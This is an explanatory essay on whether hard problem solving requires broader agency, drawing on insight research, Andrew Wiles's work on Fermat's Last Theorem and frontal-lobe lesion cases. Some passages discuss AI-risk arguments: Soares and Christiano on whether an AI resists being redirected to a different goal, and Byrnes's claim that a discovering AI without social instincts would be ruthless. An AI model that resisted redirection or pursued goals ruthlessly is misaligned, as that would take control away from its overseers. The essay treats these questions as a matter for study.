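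The same thing happened on average across the sessions. Mean surprisal was 1.23 shortly before an insight and 1.25 shortly after, compared with 1.07 at other times, and it began to rise more than two minutes before the mathematician spoke. To check that this wasn't chance, the researchers shuffled the order of events within each session 500 times. Only about 3% of the shuffled versions showed as large a rise before the insights.

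This is a small effect from a small sample. A surprisal of 1.07 corresponds to a probability of about 48%, and 1.23 to about 43%, so an observer could hardly use the change to predict a particular insight. The main analysis covers six mathematicians, 12 sessions and 24 insights, and excludes a pilot with a seventh mathematician. The researchers counted only insights that people expressed aloud. Any silent ones were counted as part of the "other times", which would make the true difference larger than the measured one.

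### Gradual causes and sudden results

Tabatabaeian and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model to show how a sudden insight could have a gradual cause. Understanding, *U*, runs from 0 for complete misconception to 1 for perfect understanding. A drive to find new ideas pushes it up, and attachment to the first idea pulls it back. The strength of the drive is γ, and *U* changes at the rate

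d*U*/d*t* = γ(1 − *U*)² / (0.1² + (1 − *U*)²) − *U*(1 − *U*)

plus some random noise. Without the noise, a solver who starts out confused settles at a *U* of about 0.27 when γ is 0.20, and at about 0.42 when γ is 0.25. The pull of the old idea is strongest near the middle of the scale. Once γ passes 0.26 the drive can overcome it, and at 0.27 the solver's understanding climbs all the way to about 0.96. A slight increase in the drive has taken her from confusion to near-complete understanding.

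As γ approaches the critical value, the confused state also becomes less stable, so small disturbances move *U* further and the solver's behaviour becomes harder to predict. This is why the researchers expected surprisal to rise. They don't offer the model as a realistic account of a mind, and they raise γ by hand instead of explaining why it rises. But the model shows that an idea's sudden arrival is no evidence that the process behind it was sudden or unrelated to the earlier work.

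The blackboard recordings don't establish the cause. A mathematician who was getting nowhere may have decided to look for new connections, which would be an act of control. Or frustration may have made her less attached to her first idea without any decision on her part, or she may have noticed a connection by accident while looking at the board. In Scientific American's *Scientists See ‘Eureka’ Moments in Mathematicians’ Chalkboard Writings*, the physicist and mathematician Cristopher Moore, who wasn't involved, suggested combining the statistics with detailed interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking. Interviews would help identify deliberate changes of approach, but people would be less able to explain changes they hadn't chosen.

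### Seeing the problem differently, or noticing a lack of progress

Psychologists have argued for decades about what causes insight. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, contrast two views. On the "special-process" view, insight depends on processes the solver isn't aware of. On the "business-as-usual" view, people solve insight problems the same way they solve any others.

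Stellan Ohlsson proposed that people get stuck on a problem because past experience leads them to represent it at first in a way that excludes the solution, and that they stay stuck until this representation changes. He, Günther Knoblich and other colleagues tested this with false sums made of matchsticks, which people had to correct by moving one match. In IV = III + III, the solver only has to move the I to the other side of the V. XI = III + III is harder, because she has to stop seeing the X as a single symbol and slide one of its matches to make a V. To correct III = III + III, she has to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign, which means giving up the assumption that only the numbers can change. On this theory, solvers mostly don't control these changes of representation.

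James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle gave ordinary search a larger role. They studied a puzzle in which people have to join nine dots, arranged in three rows of three, with four connected straight lines, some of which must go beyond the square. Metcalfe and Wiebe note that when Weisberg and Alba gave people the supposedly crucial hint for insight problems, it didn't ensure that they found the solution. This casts doubt on the usual explanation for why the nine-dot puzzle is hard, which is that people assume they must stay inside the square.

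MacGregor and colleagues suggested that people choose lines that cross many dots, and check whether they are crossing enough to finish within the allowed number of lines. The table shows the progress of someone who draws along three sides of the square.

| Line | Dots left before it | Average needed per line | Dots it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
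| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The solver seems to be making enough progress until the last line, so she has no reason to look for a different kind of move. Someone who plans further ahead foresees the failure and looks for alternatives sooner. On this theory, insight begins when a solver engaged in goal-directed search notices that she is making too little progress, much as Schoenfeld's better solvers did when they abandoned a calculation.

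In 2003 the psychologist Gary Jones compared the two theories using a puzzle about getting a car out of a crowded car park. He found some support for both, but Ohlsson's theory predicted people's performance better. The theories are also partly about different stages. Noticing a lack of progress gives the solver a reason to want a new idea but doesn't supply one. Euler could have noticed that no route across the bridges of Königsberg was working without thinking to count the bridges.

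### Does insight count against the 2021 claim?

Yudkowsky never claimed that a solver must compare her options and pick each step for its predicted result, since he didn't think that search required planning or putting consequences into words. If consequentialist cognition did mean that, insight would be a clear counterexample. Poincaré, for example, did not weigh non-Euclidean geometry against other ideas as he boarded the omnibus.

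Poincaré's own theory describes a search in which his unconscious mind generates a great many combinations and lets through only a few, which it selects for beauty. His goal, however, was to find true results about certain functions. He thought the most beautiful combinations were also the most useful, because both reveal a mathematical law, but he knew there were exceptions. His false inspirations would nearly always have been elegant if they had been true. On this account, unconscious search uses a rough substitute for the solver's goal, so the solver needs to verify the results to catch errors.

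Wallas doubted that an aesthetic instinct alone could drive Poincaré's thinking. Hadamard replied that Wallas was confusing the motive for working on a problem with the mechanism that selects ideas. He added that his own ideas did seem to come to him because they were beautiful. But mathematicians can compare only the ideas that reach consciousness, so neither Hadamard nor Poincaré could know which ideas had been filtered out.

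Insights seem to be relevant to the solver's problems, which is some evidence that her goal guides the process that produces them. But this relevance may partly reflect which thoughts people report. Poincaré presumably had many unrelated thoughts on that excursion, and he had no reason to mention them in a lecture on mathematical discovery. Sio and Ormerod's finding about preparation is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on which ideas people chose to remember. Even so, working longer before a break could help by storing more of the problem in memory, whether or not any goal remains active during the break.

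To test whether incubation needs a continuing goal, researchers could interrupt two groups at the same point in a problem and tell only one that they would return to it. If those who thought they had finished gained just as much from the break, a continuing goal would not be needed. If they gained much less, Yudkowsky's view would have some support that doesn't depend on redescribing every useful thought as the result of a hidden search.

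### Thinking as something people do

Some philosophers would say that insight, like most thought, arrives without being chosen. In *Mental Ballistics or the Involuntariness of Spontaneity* (2003), Galen Strawson argued that most thinking merely happens to us. A person can't decide to have a particular thought unless she already has it in mind, and then there is nothing left to decide. She can, however, turn her mind to a subject, bring it back when it wanders, and wait for a thought to come.

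Thoughts arrive unchosen in routine work as well as in inspiration. A student who asks herself what 3 + 4 is chooses the question but not the answer that comes to mind. So if an unchosen thought were enough to refute the 2021 claim, school algebra would refute it as well as Poincaré's insight on the omnibus does. But the student can rely on the answer coming to her, whereas a mathematician may wait years for an insight or never have it.

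The usual reply is that people act by setting up the conditions for a thought. A gardener can't make a seed sprout by deciding it should, but she still grows tomatoes. The philosopher Alfred Mele similarly distinguishes remembering something, which is not an action, from getting oneself to remember it, which can be. Strawson accepts that turning one's mind to a problem is an action, so the disagreement is largely about whether the thinking that follows is also something the person does.

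For the 2021 argument, it may be enough that a solver sets up the conditions for insight. Suppose she thinks another hour at her desk has a one-in-twenty chance of giving her a useful idea, and an hour's walk a one-in-ten chance. She can choose the walk for its predicted result without knowing what the idea will be. The step *x* is the walk, and the result *r* is having some idea that gets her past the obstacle. Hadamard seems to have worked this way. He often left a problem and came back to it later, and he always recommended this to beginners who consulted him.

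Poincaré's case fits the reply less well. His hard work on the problems prepared him for his insights, but he did not take the breaks that came before them in order to get ideas. He went to the seaside because he was disgusted with his failure, and to Mont-Valérien to do his military service.

Poincaré's problem evidently stayed with him through these changes of place and occupation, but that doesn't require broader agency. Hadamard compares insight to trying to remember a name, giving up, and having it come back later while thinking of something else. The name returns because of the earlier effort, and we wouldn't take this as a sign of lasting ambition. But Poincaré also decided to check his result when he went home to Caen, and to take up the unfinished question again and write the final memoir after his military service. Colliding ideas don't explain why he still wanted to do these things.

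## What keeps a mathematician at a problem for years?

In most experiments on problem solving, the researcher chooses the problem and the session ends within an hour or so. A mathematician may work for years on a problem that nobody asked her to solve. She has to keep wanting the answer through long periods without progress, and arrange her life so that she can continue. If strong problem solving ever depends on broader agency, it should do so in long-term work like this.

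### Andrew Wiles and Fermat's Last Theorem

In the NOVA interview *Solving Fermat*, the British mathematician Andrew Wiles recalled finding Fermat's Last Theorem in a public library when he was ten and knowing that he would never let it go. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote in 1637 that he had a proof, but nobody else had one until Wiles completed his in 1994.

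He did put it aside for about a decade, though. As a teenager he had tried methods that Fermat might have known, and as a student he had studied those of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. When he became a researcher, he decided that these techniques didn't get to the root of the problem and that he could spend years on it without making progress, so he worked on other things.

He came back to it in 1986 because other people had found a new subgoal. Gerhard Frey had suggested using a hypothetical solution, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, to define the curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ⁿ)(*x* + *b*ⁿ). It is an elliptic curve, a type that number theorists had long studied. According to the modularity conjecture, every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is matched with a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Ken Ribet proved that Frey's curve could have no such match. So if the conjecture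 held for curves like Frey's, Fermat's equation had no solutions.

Wiles told Raussen (2016), in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles*, that the conjecture was a roadblock in the middle of modern mathematics. Partial results about it would therefore be worth having even if he never finished. Suppose a mathematician values a proof at 100 and a safer problem at 15, and has a one-in-twenty chance of finding the proof. If failure leaves her with nothing, the hard problem is worth only 5 on average. If a failed attempt still produces results worth 20, the hard problem is worth 24 on average, and she should try it.

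Wiles then worked almost entirely in secret, because he thought spectators would destroy his concentration. He told his wife about the problem on their honeymoon. He thought about it from when he woke up until he went to sleep, and could relax only with his children, who wanted a story and weren't interested in Fermat.

He also had to learn new methods. His doctoral supervisor, John Coates, had started him on elliptic curves, which turned out to be the right field, but by 1991 his approach had stalled. He spent months mastering a recent method due to Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach. In May 1993 a sentence in a research paper suggested how to complete the last step, and he announced the proof in lectures (Plus, *Andrew Wiles*, 2016).

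A referee's questions then led Wiles to an error in a crucial part of the argument. He spent about a year trying to repair it and invited his former student Richard Taylor to help. In September 1994, while working out exactly why the Kolyvagin–Flach method failed, he saw how to rescue an approach he had given up three years earlier. In a film transcript published by PBS, he calls this the most important moment of his working life and can't finish his next sentence.

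This account is Wiles's own memory of a success. Interviewers rarely talk to mathematicians who spend seven years on a famous problem and fail, so his case shows what long work can involve but not which of his habits explain his success.

Wiles's decision to keep quiet does show that long work can require more than choosing lemmas. He was predicting how other people would behave rather than what would follow from a formula, though he mostly wanted them to leave him alone. A student who needs a lemma about even numbers doesn't need to make that kind of prediction.

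### What mathematicians say they want

Wiles won many prizes, but according to Simon Singh's website, money, awards and honour did not drive him. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English mathematician G. H. Hardy openly counted ambition as a motive, alongside intellectual curiosity and professional pride. By ambition he meant a desire for reputation and the position or money it brings. He thought the other motives would come to nothing without curiosity. He also said he wouldn't believe a mathematician who claimed to work mainly to benefit humanity.

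In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American geometer William Thurston recalled proving theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, so fast that other people left the field, even though plenty of interesting questions remained. He had assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, but he came to think that they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and also needed credit for theorems of their own. When he moved on to another area, he put much more effort into helping others understand it.

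Terence Tao made a related point in 2026, when he described solving problems as a proxy for understanding. Recently, a problem was solved without that understanding. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, describes the proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that solutions in three dimensions can break down in a finite time. About ten thousand AI agents produced it in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. When Gamburd wrote about it soon afterwards, he knew of nobody who had read all 166 pages.

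These motives are easy to confuse because a mathematician who proves a theorem and publishes it usually satisfies all of them at once. In less common cases, different motives would lead her to react differently.

| What she wants | Someone else publishes a proof she can follow | Someone secretly gives her a clear proof to publish as her own | A computer checks a proof that nobody can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
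| The theorem proved | Pleased | Pleased | Pleased |
| To understand why it is true | Pleased | Pleased | Disappointed |
| To find the proof herself | Disappointed | Disappointed | Disappointed |
| Reputation | Disappointed | Pleased | Disappointed |

After Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, people told him that he had taken away their problem and asked whether he could give them another. They evidently wanted more than to see the theorem proved. Most were probably amateurs with little hope of fame, so it seems most likely that they wanted to find a proof themselves.

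When people explain their motives, they may be offering only a plausible theory of why they acted, as Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at behaviour. *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, compared winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with similarly accomplished mathematicians who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the winners published less and tried unfamiliar topics more often. The prospect of a medal may have kept them on topics that produced papers, or the medal may have given them the security to take risks. Either way, they kept doing mathematics when they no longer had the medal to compete for, which suggests that ambition had affected what they worked on more than whether they worked.

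Motivation is related to progress among schoolchildren too. *Predicting Long-Term Growth in Students' Mathematics Achievement* (Murayama et al., 2013) followed about 3,500 German pupils for five years. Intelligence was strongly related to how good pupils were at the start but not to how much they improved. Pupils improved more if they enjoyed mathematics for its own sake, felt in control of their results and tried to connect ideas. Success may also have made them enjoy it more. The study provides little evidence about problems that take seven years, and nothing in it suggests that the pupils needed ambitions outside mathematics.

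### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

By 2023, people were remarking that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asking when those who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversation, answered in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. He thought this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

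He said that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. He did not claim that such an AI feels anything. In one of his examples, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

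He argues that long tasks in a complicated world bring surprises that no initial plan can cover. Suppose each month of research can turn out in three ways, each calling for a different next step. A complete plan for seven years would need about 10⁴⁰ branches. It is far easier to look at what happened each month and work out how to get back on course. Anyone who switched to a new target after each setback would not reach the original one.

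Wiles fits this description well. He kept the same target when a method stalled, and again when his announced proof turned out to have a gap. But Soares regarded the connection between wanting and reaching a distant target as almost a tautology, which limits what the example can add. If wanting means reaching a distant target despite obstacles, then someone who completed a seven-year proof almost certainly wanted something in this sense. It doesn't follow that Wiles was pursuing anything outside mathematics.

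Soares added that what an agent wants may differ from what its training rewarded. Humans evolved under pressure to leave descendants, but they want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. Similarly, a mathematician may produce theorems because she wants understanding or reputation. Her persistence is evidence that she steadily wants something, but not of what she wants.

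Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied that Soares was overstating the connection. He agreed that more powerful AIs would be more likely to want things, but he expected this to come from general competence at earning reward during training, rather than from skill at long tasks in particular. Suppose a system is good at saying which action would do most to bring about X. Someone could test whether it wants X by asking it how to bring about Y instead. If it switches without resistance, it may only be good at working out which actions lead to which results. People could then control what it pursues by changing the request, but arguments about AI risk usually assume that they can't.

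Others in the discussion replied that a system could want something without wanting X. A person who answers a question about how to destroy the world doesn't want to destroy it, but probably has some other reason for answering.

The same mathematician can pass Christiano's test at one time and fail it at another. Wiles took up elliptic curves because Coates proposed them, and he did excellent work on them, so he could apply his skill to a goal that someone else chose. But in 1990 he would not have exchanged Fermat's theorem for another famous problem, and he said afterwards that no other could hold him in the same way.

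Soares therefore seems right that long work needs something to keep bringing the effort back to its target. But Christiano's question of whether the solver would accept a different target is more informative about broader agency, because a solver could pursue a proof relentlessly for years and still stop if someone asked her to.

### Pride in the first step

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's reward system shapes human motives, accepts much of Soares's argument. But in a review of the post, he pointed out that an AI, like a person, could want both to reach a distant goal and to act with integrity, and could choose integrity when the two conflict.

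In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) discusses consequentialist preferences, a narrower idea than Yudkowsky's consequentialist cognition. These are preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, and especially long after. Someone who wants to be a good friend also cares about what she does along the way, and may use all her intelligence and creativity to be one. Byrnes thinks a mind needs some consequentialist preferences to accomplish ambitious things, but can have others as well. Yudkowsky had cited John von Neumann as a gifted man with wide interests, and Byrnes uses the same example to show that great ability doesn't require pure consequentialism.

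Byrnes also has a theory of what keeps people working towards distant goals. His example, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025), is an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 1% a day, a reward seven years away would count for less than a hundred-billionth of its full value. Byrnes's more basic objection to explaining the student's choice by such rewards is that she has never been a doctor, so the rewards of being one can't have taught her to take chemistry.

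Something must therefore make the class attractive now. Byrnes thinks it is almost always what he calls Approval Reward, the pleasure people get when someone they care about thinks well of them, or when they imagine it. Someone saving for a car may give up treats for three months, but she is also proud of her plan and tells her friends about it. He thinks this explains why people are suspicious of those who take high-paying jobs to give the money away. Taking the job earns little admiration, so onlookers assume the real motive is the salary.

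Wiles's secrecy is hard for this theory to explain. For seven years he hid his work from the people whose admiration would have meant most to him, apart from his wife. Byrnes could answer that imagined admiration also motivates people, and Wiles may well have pictured the day he announced his proof. But if imagined approval can always substitute for real approval, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

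Wiles described a reward that came sooner and didn't obviously involve other people. He compared research to a dark mansion, where he stumbled over the furniture for about six months in each room before finding the light switch. According to the University of Oxford's *Sir Andrew Wiles*, he said the real thrill was "suddenly seeing everything clarified and beautiful". Approval may explain the savings plan better than it explains the hours Wiles spent looking for patterns.

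If Byrnes is even partly right, human persistence is weaker evidence for the 2021 claim than it seems. A person who works on a problem for seven years may be motivated each day by enjoyment of that day's work, or pride in it, rather than by a preference about the distant future. Her distant goal may mainly determine which work gives her these feelings.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that an AI can accomplish impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that fulfil its desires about the future. He attributes language, science and industry to the second method, because people invented them with no earlier example to copy. He thinks that social instincts stop most people from being ruthless when they use this method, and that a machine that made discoveries in the same way without those instincts would be ruthless by default.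 On his view, people's motives for long work are peculiar to them, but he does not find this reassuring about AI, because an AI without those motives would be more single-minded.

### Goals that people take up and drop

A different account of persistence starts from games. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen observed that people usually take up means for the sake of an end, but many players take up the end of winning for the sake of the struggle. They have to care about winning during the game, or there would be no struggle to enjoy, but they drop the goal when the game is over. In Twister, for example, players try to keep their balance in awkward positions, and falling over is fun only if everyone is really trying to stay up.

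Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review experiments which suggest that the act of choosing a goal makes people want it more. In one, adults and children chose between two goals before or after learning what each would require. Those who chose first tended to stick to their choice after learning this, although they had put nothing into it yet. In another, people working towards a goal increasingly ignored information about better alternatives but still noticed when their own goal lost value.

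Holton and colleagues argue that this stubbornness is often useful. It saves people from reconsidering everything, protects them from passing temptations, and gives them a reason to act when the real benefit is distant or hard to measure. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, someone takes up football for exercise and company, but during the match she wants to win. She can decide what to do next by trying to score, but not by trying to be healthy. Fermat's theorem may have similarly helped Wiles decide what to work on each morning, which wanting to understand number theory would hardly have done.

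Holton and colleagues differ from Byrnes on where the daily reward comes from. They hold that progress towards a goal is rewarding in itself, so nobody has to admire it. For example, a child alone with her bricks may be determined to build a tower, then knock it down as soon as it is finished.

Such goals can be very odd. Gareth Wild set out to park in every space in one supermarket's car park. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that even foolish or unachievable goals are valuable, because they give people something to evaluate ideas and plans against, and so lead them to ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. Other people can then use those ideas without sharing the original goal. *Play*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats as speculative the similar idea that people enjoy arbitrary problems because problems support thinking.

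Fermat's theorem fits this suggestion. It had almost no applications, but in the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer's attempts to prove it produced much of what became algebraic number theory. Wiles said a good problem is defined by the mathematics it generates.

Andrew Wiles doesn't fit Nguyen's model perfectly, since few players keep the same game in mind for thirty years. But his goal did end once he had the proof. He told NOVA that he felt some sadness, a sense of achievement and a sense of freedom, and that his mind was now at rest. He had wanted the proof intensely, but he seems to have wanted little else to change as a result.

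A critic can reply that the temporary goal depends on lasting ones. One commenter on Soares's post compared many human wants to an apple-pie business, which forms when pies are profitable and closes without resistance when they aren't. Another pointed out that the owner wants money throughout. Nguyen's player likewise has a lasting interest in enjoying herself, which is why she sits down to play and would leave if the house caught fire. The model shows that someone can want a goal intensely without wanting much beyond it, but not that a mind with no lasting aims could choose such goals for itself.

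### Direction from other people

Some of the lasting aims may belong to other people or institutions. Princeton paid Wiles while he worked, Coates had chosen Wiles's field, and a referee told Wiles of his error. Number theorists had also agreed that the modularity conjecture mattered, which made working on it "professionally acceptable," in Wiles's words.

Institutions also affect how people act on their motives. Gamburd describes how Niccolò Tartaglia revealed his solution of cubic equations only under an oath of secrecy, and how Isaac Newton sent Gottfried Leibniz his method of calculus as an anagram. Later, academies and journals credited a result to whoever printed it first, so an ambitious mathematician who would once have hidden a discovery had a reason to publish it.

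Proving Fermat's Last Theorem took more than 350 years, and nobody worked on it from beginning to end. Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura developed the modularity conjecture decades before anyone linked it to Fermat. Wiles said that professionals had nearly forgotten Fermat's problem in the twentieth century, and he called it a wonderful coincidence that his own training was in the right field. A community can therefore solve a problem that takes centuries even when its members mostly want other things, much as a company can carry out a ten-year plan with employees who want to finish the week's work.

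Other people can also take over much of a mathematician's practical planning. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, had no settled home for most of his career and travelled from one colleague's house to the next. His friend Ronald Graham looked after his money. Erdős had a lasting aim, to do mathematics, but other people did much of the practical work that let him keep pursuing it.

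The Navier–Stokes proof divided the work even further. The Clay Mathematics Institute had put the problem on its list of prize problems in 2000. The strategy drew on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing similar solutions by hand for simpler equations. The AI agents then did the equivalent of about a hundred years of continuous running in less than four days. The whole system may have wanted the proof in Soares's sense, but nobody had to keep it interested for seven years. A mathematician needs her drives partly to keep her working for as long as human thinking takes.

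General drives such as curiosity, pride and the wish for approval keep people working on mathematical problems for years, and people may well need them. But the work itself seems to require only that something keeps returning to the problem, someone judges which problems are worth the time, and someone secures the means to continue. Wiles did most of this himself, while in other cases different people and institutions shared it.

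Yudkowsky's side has a stronger case where institutions give little direction. Many number theorists besides Wiles heard about Ribet's theorem in 1986 and had a salary, the right training and a wish to be famous. Most thought the modularity conjecture was out of reach, which was sensible by ordinary professional standards. Wiles had no better idea than they did of how to prove it, but he had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since he was ten.

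## Can problem solving survive when everyday agency is damaged?

Andrew Wiles could find lemmas, choose a problem and arrange seven years of his life around it. Healthy mathematicians usually have all these abilities. But brain injuries sometimes remove one ability and leave another intact, a pattern neuropsychologists call a dissociation. If someone could no longer manage her own life but could still solve hard problems, that would be evidence that solving them doesn't require broader agency.

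### What a dissociation can show

When a patient can no longer do one task but can still do another, the lost task may just have been more demanding. Suppose that solving puzzles and running a household both draw on a single general ability, of which a healthy person has 100 units. Puzzles need 40 units and a household needs 70. A person left with 50 units after an injury can still solve puzzles but can't run a household, even though the injury damaged only one ability.

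That explanation fails if another patient can run a household but can't solve puzzles, because anyone with 70 units has more than enough for puzzles. Neuropsychologists therefore put more trust in a double dissociation, in which different patients have opposite losses. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* describes an example from Goel and colleagues' research on logic. People with damage to the left prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, had trouble with problems that had a definite answer, such as "A is greater than B, and B is greater than C. Is A greater than C?" People with damage on the right had trouble when the information left the answer open, as in "A is greater than both B and C. Is B greater than C?" A difference in difficulty between the two kinds of problem can't explain both results.

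Two abilities may depend on something in common even if each can be lost while the other survives. A lamp and a radio can each break while the other keeps working, but a power cut stops both.

### The accountant who could not choose a restaurant

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had been prudent and responsible at work and at home. When he was 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised, and that a reckless business venture bankrupted him. His marriage ended, he had a brief relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents.

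*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports that EVR, an accountant, still had an IQ of over 130 after the operation. He also scored well on tests meant to detect frontal damage, such as producing many words quickly. Yet simple tasks took him hours. *Economic and social values in the brain* quotes the original report on how he could spend that long deciding where to eat, going through each restaurant's seating plan and the details of its menu.

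In terms of Yudkowsky's formula, EVR could apparently list the options *x* and describe the results *r*, but had trouble assigning the scores *s(r)*. Research on groups of people with similar injuries supports this reading. Schneider and Koenigs report that these patients choose less consistently than other people. When they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they don't reliably choose X over Z. They also tend to imagine future events that are closer to the present, and rewards lose value for them more quickly with delay.

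The Iowa Gambling Task tests such choices in the laboratory. People draw cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses them money. Two decks make money in the long run and the other two lose it, but keeping an exact tally is too hard. Healthy people gradually move to the good decks and begin to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad one. People with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't show this warning reaction. A study of 344 people linked poor performance on the task most strongly to ventromedial damage, and linked poor scores on tests of executive function (planning, switching and self-control) to damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. The separation is incomplete, since damage higher up on the side of the frontal lobes can also impair performance on the gambling task.

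Someone working on a set problem needs few of these preferences, because the problem determines what counts as success. EVR's case therefore suggests that a person can lose much of the ability to weigh options in life and still solve problems that other people set.

Newstead and colleagues describe a wider group of patients who can explain a sensible way to do something and then fail to do it. These patients resemble Ngo's planner that only writes out plans, and are evidence for his view that planning can occur without pursuing the plan. But this evidence doesn't rebut Yudkowsky's reply that most of the danger lies in the planning, since somebody else could carry out the plan.

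People with injuries like EVR's sometimes plan poorly on paper too. Schneider and Koenigs mention experiments in which they had to draw up a savings plan, search for an apartment, or suggest what to do about an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. They produced fewer workable answers than healthy people and took longer on the apartment search. These tasks resemble everyday life more than an intelligence test does, but they still involve only thinking about what to do.

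### A loaf, a postcard and six small jobs

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three people whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, with IQs above 112, and two did well on a range of tests of frontal lobe function. The researchers then gave them two tasks that lasted 15 to 30 minutes and consisted of simple jobs.

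In the Multiple Errands Test, the patients went to a real shopping street, where they had to buy things such as a brown loaf, find information to write on a postcard, and follow rules such as spending as little as possible. Caletti, Paoli and colleagues (2013), in *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients*, describe a later version for hospitals with 12 small tasks, including collecting an envelope from a secretary, buying a bottle of water, finding out how many parking spaces visitors have, and telephoning the examiner about 20 minutes after starting. In the Six Element Test, the patients worked through six small tasks in any order they liked.

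All three had severe difficulties with both tests, and typically spent too long on individual jobs. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as causes. They argued that the patients couldn't bring an intention back to mind after a delay when nothing around them prompted it. A patient like this might be able to repeat the instruction to telephone in 20 minutes and still not call when the time came.

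*Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a patient, Z.P. He learned two sets of actions, did something else for a while, and then had to reproduce one of the sets. He could remember both, but not which one the researchers had asked for.

These are failures of control, and they look much like those of Schoenfeld's students, who spent twenty minutes on an approach that was getting them nowhere. The students could presumably run errands, which the patients did badly despite doing well on intelligence tests. These results don't establish a double dissociation between control in mathematics and control in daily life, because the examiner in a typical intelligence test presents one question at a time and decides when to move on, so the patient needs little control of her own. To complete the comparison, someone would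 have to give such patients a long mathematical problem and let them work on it alone.

### An architect who could no longer design

In 2000 Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman described an architect with damage to the right prefrontal cortex. Chau and colleagues report that he scored average or better on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire.

Goel and Grafman asked the patient to design a new layout for their laboratory, and gave the same task to another architect of similar age and education. The patient understood the task and called it very simple. He still had extensive knowledge of architecture and used it skilfully to work out what the problem involved. But he did not begin a preliminary design until two-thirds of the session had passed. He then produced three separate fragments, developed none of them and never reached the details.

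Anyone who had seen only his normal test scores would have concluded that his problem solving had survived, but people who knew his work would have disagreed. Similarly, EVR's IQ of over 130 is poor evidence that he could still have done difficult original work.

Designing a building is an ill-structured problem, and so are many everyday problems. Chau and colleagues describe 18 people with damage at the very front of the brain who did normally on a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi but poorly when planning a trip for an imaginary couple within limits such as cost and time. This suggests that designing and everyday planning may rely on some of the same mental processes, which would support Yudkowsky's side.

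Some puzzles with a definite answer may depend on the right prefrontal cortex too. *Deconstructing Insight* reports that people with damage to this area did poorly on matchstick puzzles that had misleading cues and required them to see the problem in a new way.

Still, the link between design and everyday planning rests mainly on injuries to roughly the same part of the brain in different people. A large injury can damage two neighbouring systems at once, impairing both abilities even if neither depends on the other. The cases of EVR and the architect don't establish whether one ability depends on the other, because they don't show that either man kept the ability that the other lost. Nobody compared the two men on the same tasks.

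### A small literature that cites itself

Newstead and colleagues searched for all the published work on people who do well on tests but badly in daily life after frontal brain damage. They screened 20,537 search results and found 28 relevant documents, including news articles and a briefing for British politicians. Only seven were case studies, and six of those dated from before 2000.

Nearly half of the academic texts published since 2000 were position papers, which argued for a view and cited a handful of old cases. Some cited earlier position papers by the same people. A 2018 position paper cited a second, which cited an earlier one that its own writers had helped write. Most of the news articles then relied on the 2018 paper. A reader who counted all these texts as separate evidence would greatly overestimate how much evidence there is.

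Newstead and colleagues don't doubt that the cases are real, and they were searching for a particular pattern under particular names. The research on ventromedial damage that Schneider and Koenigs review is much larger and includes many comparisons between groups. The warning applies mainly to the claim most relevant here, that intelligence stays intact while a person loses the ability to manage everyday life. Researchers are also more likely to write up a brilliant patient who can't choose a restaurant than one who has lost both abilities, so the published cases can't show how often people lose one ability and keep the other.

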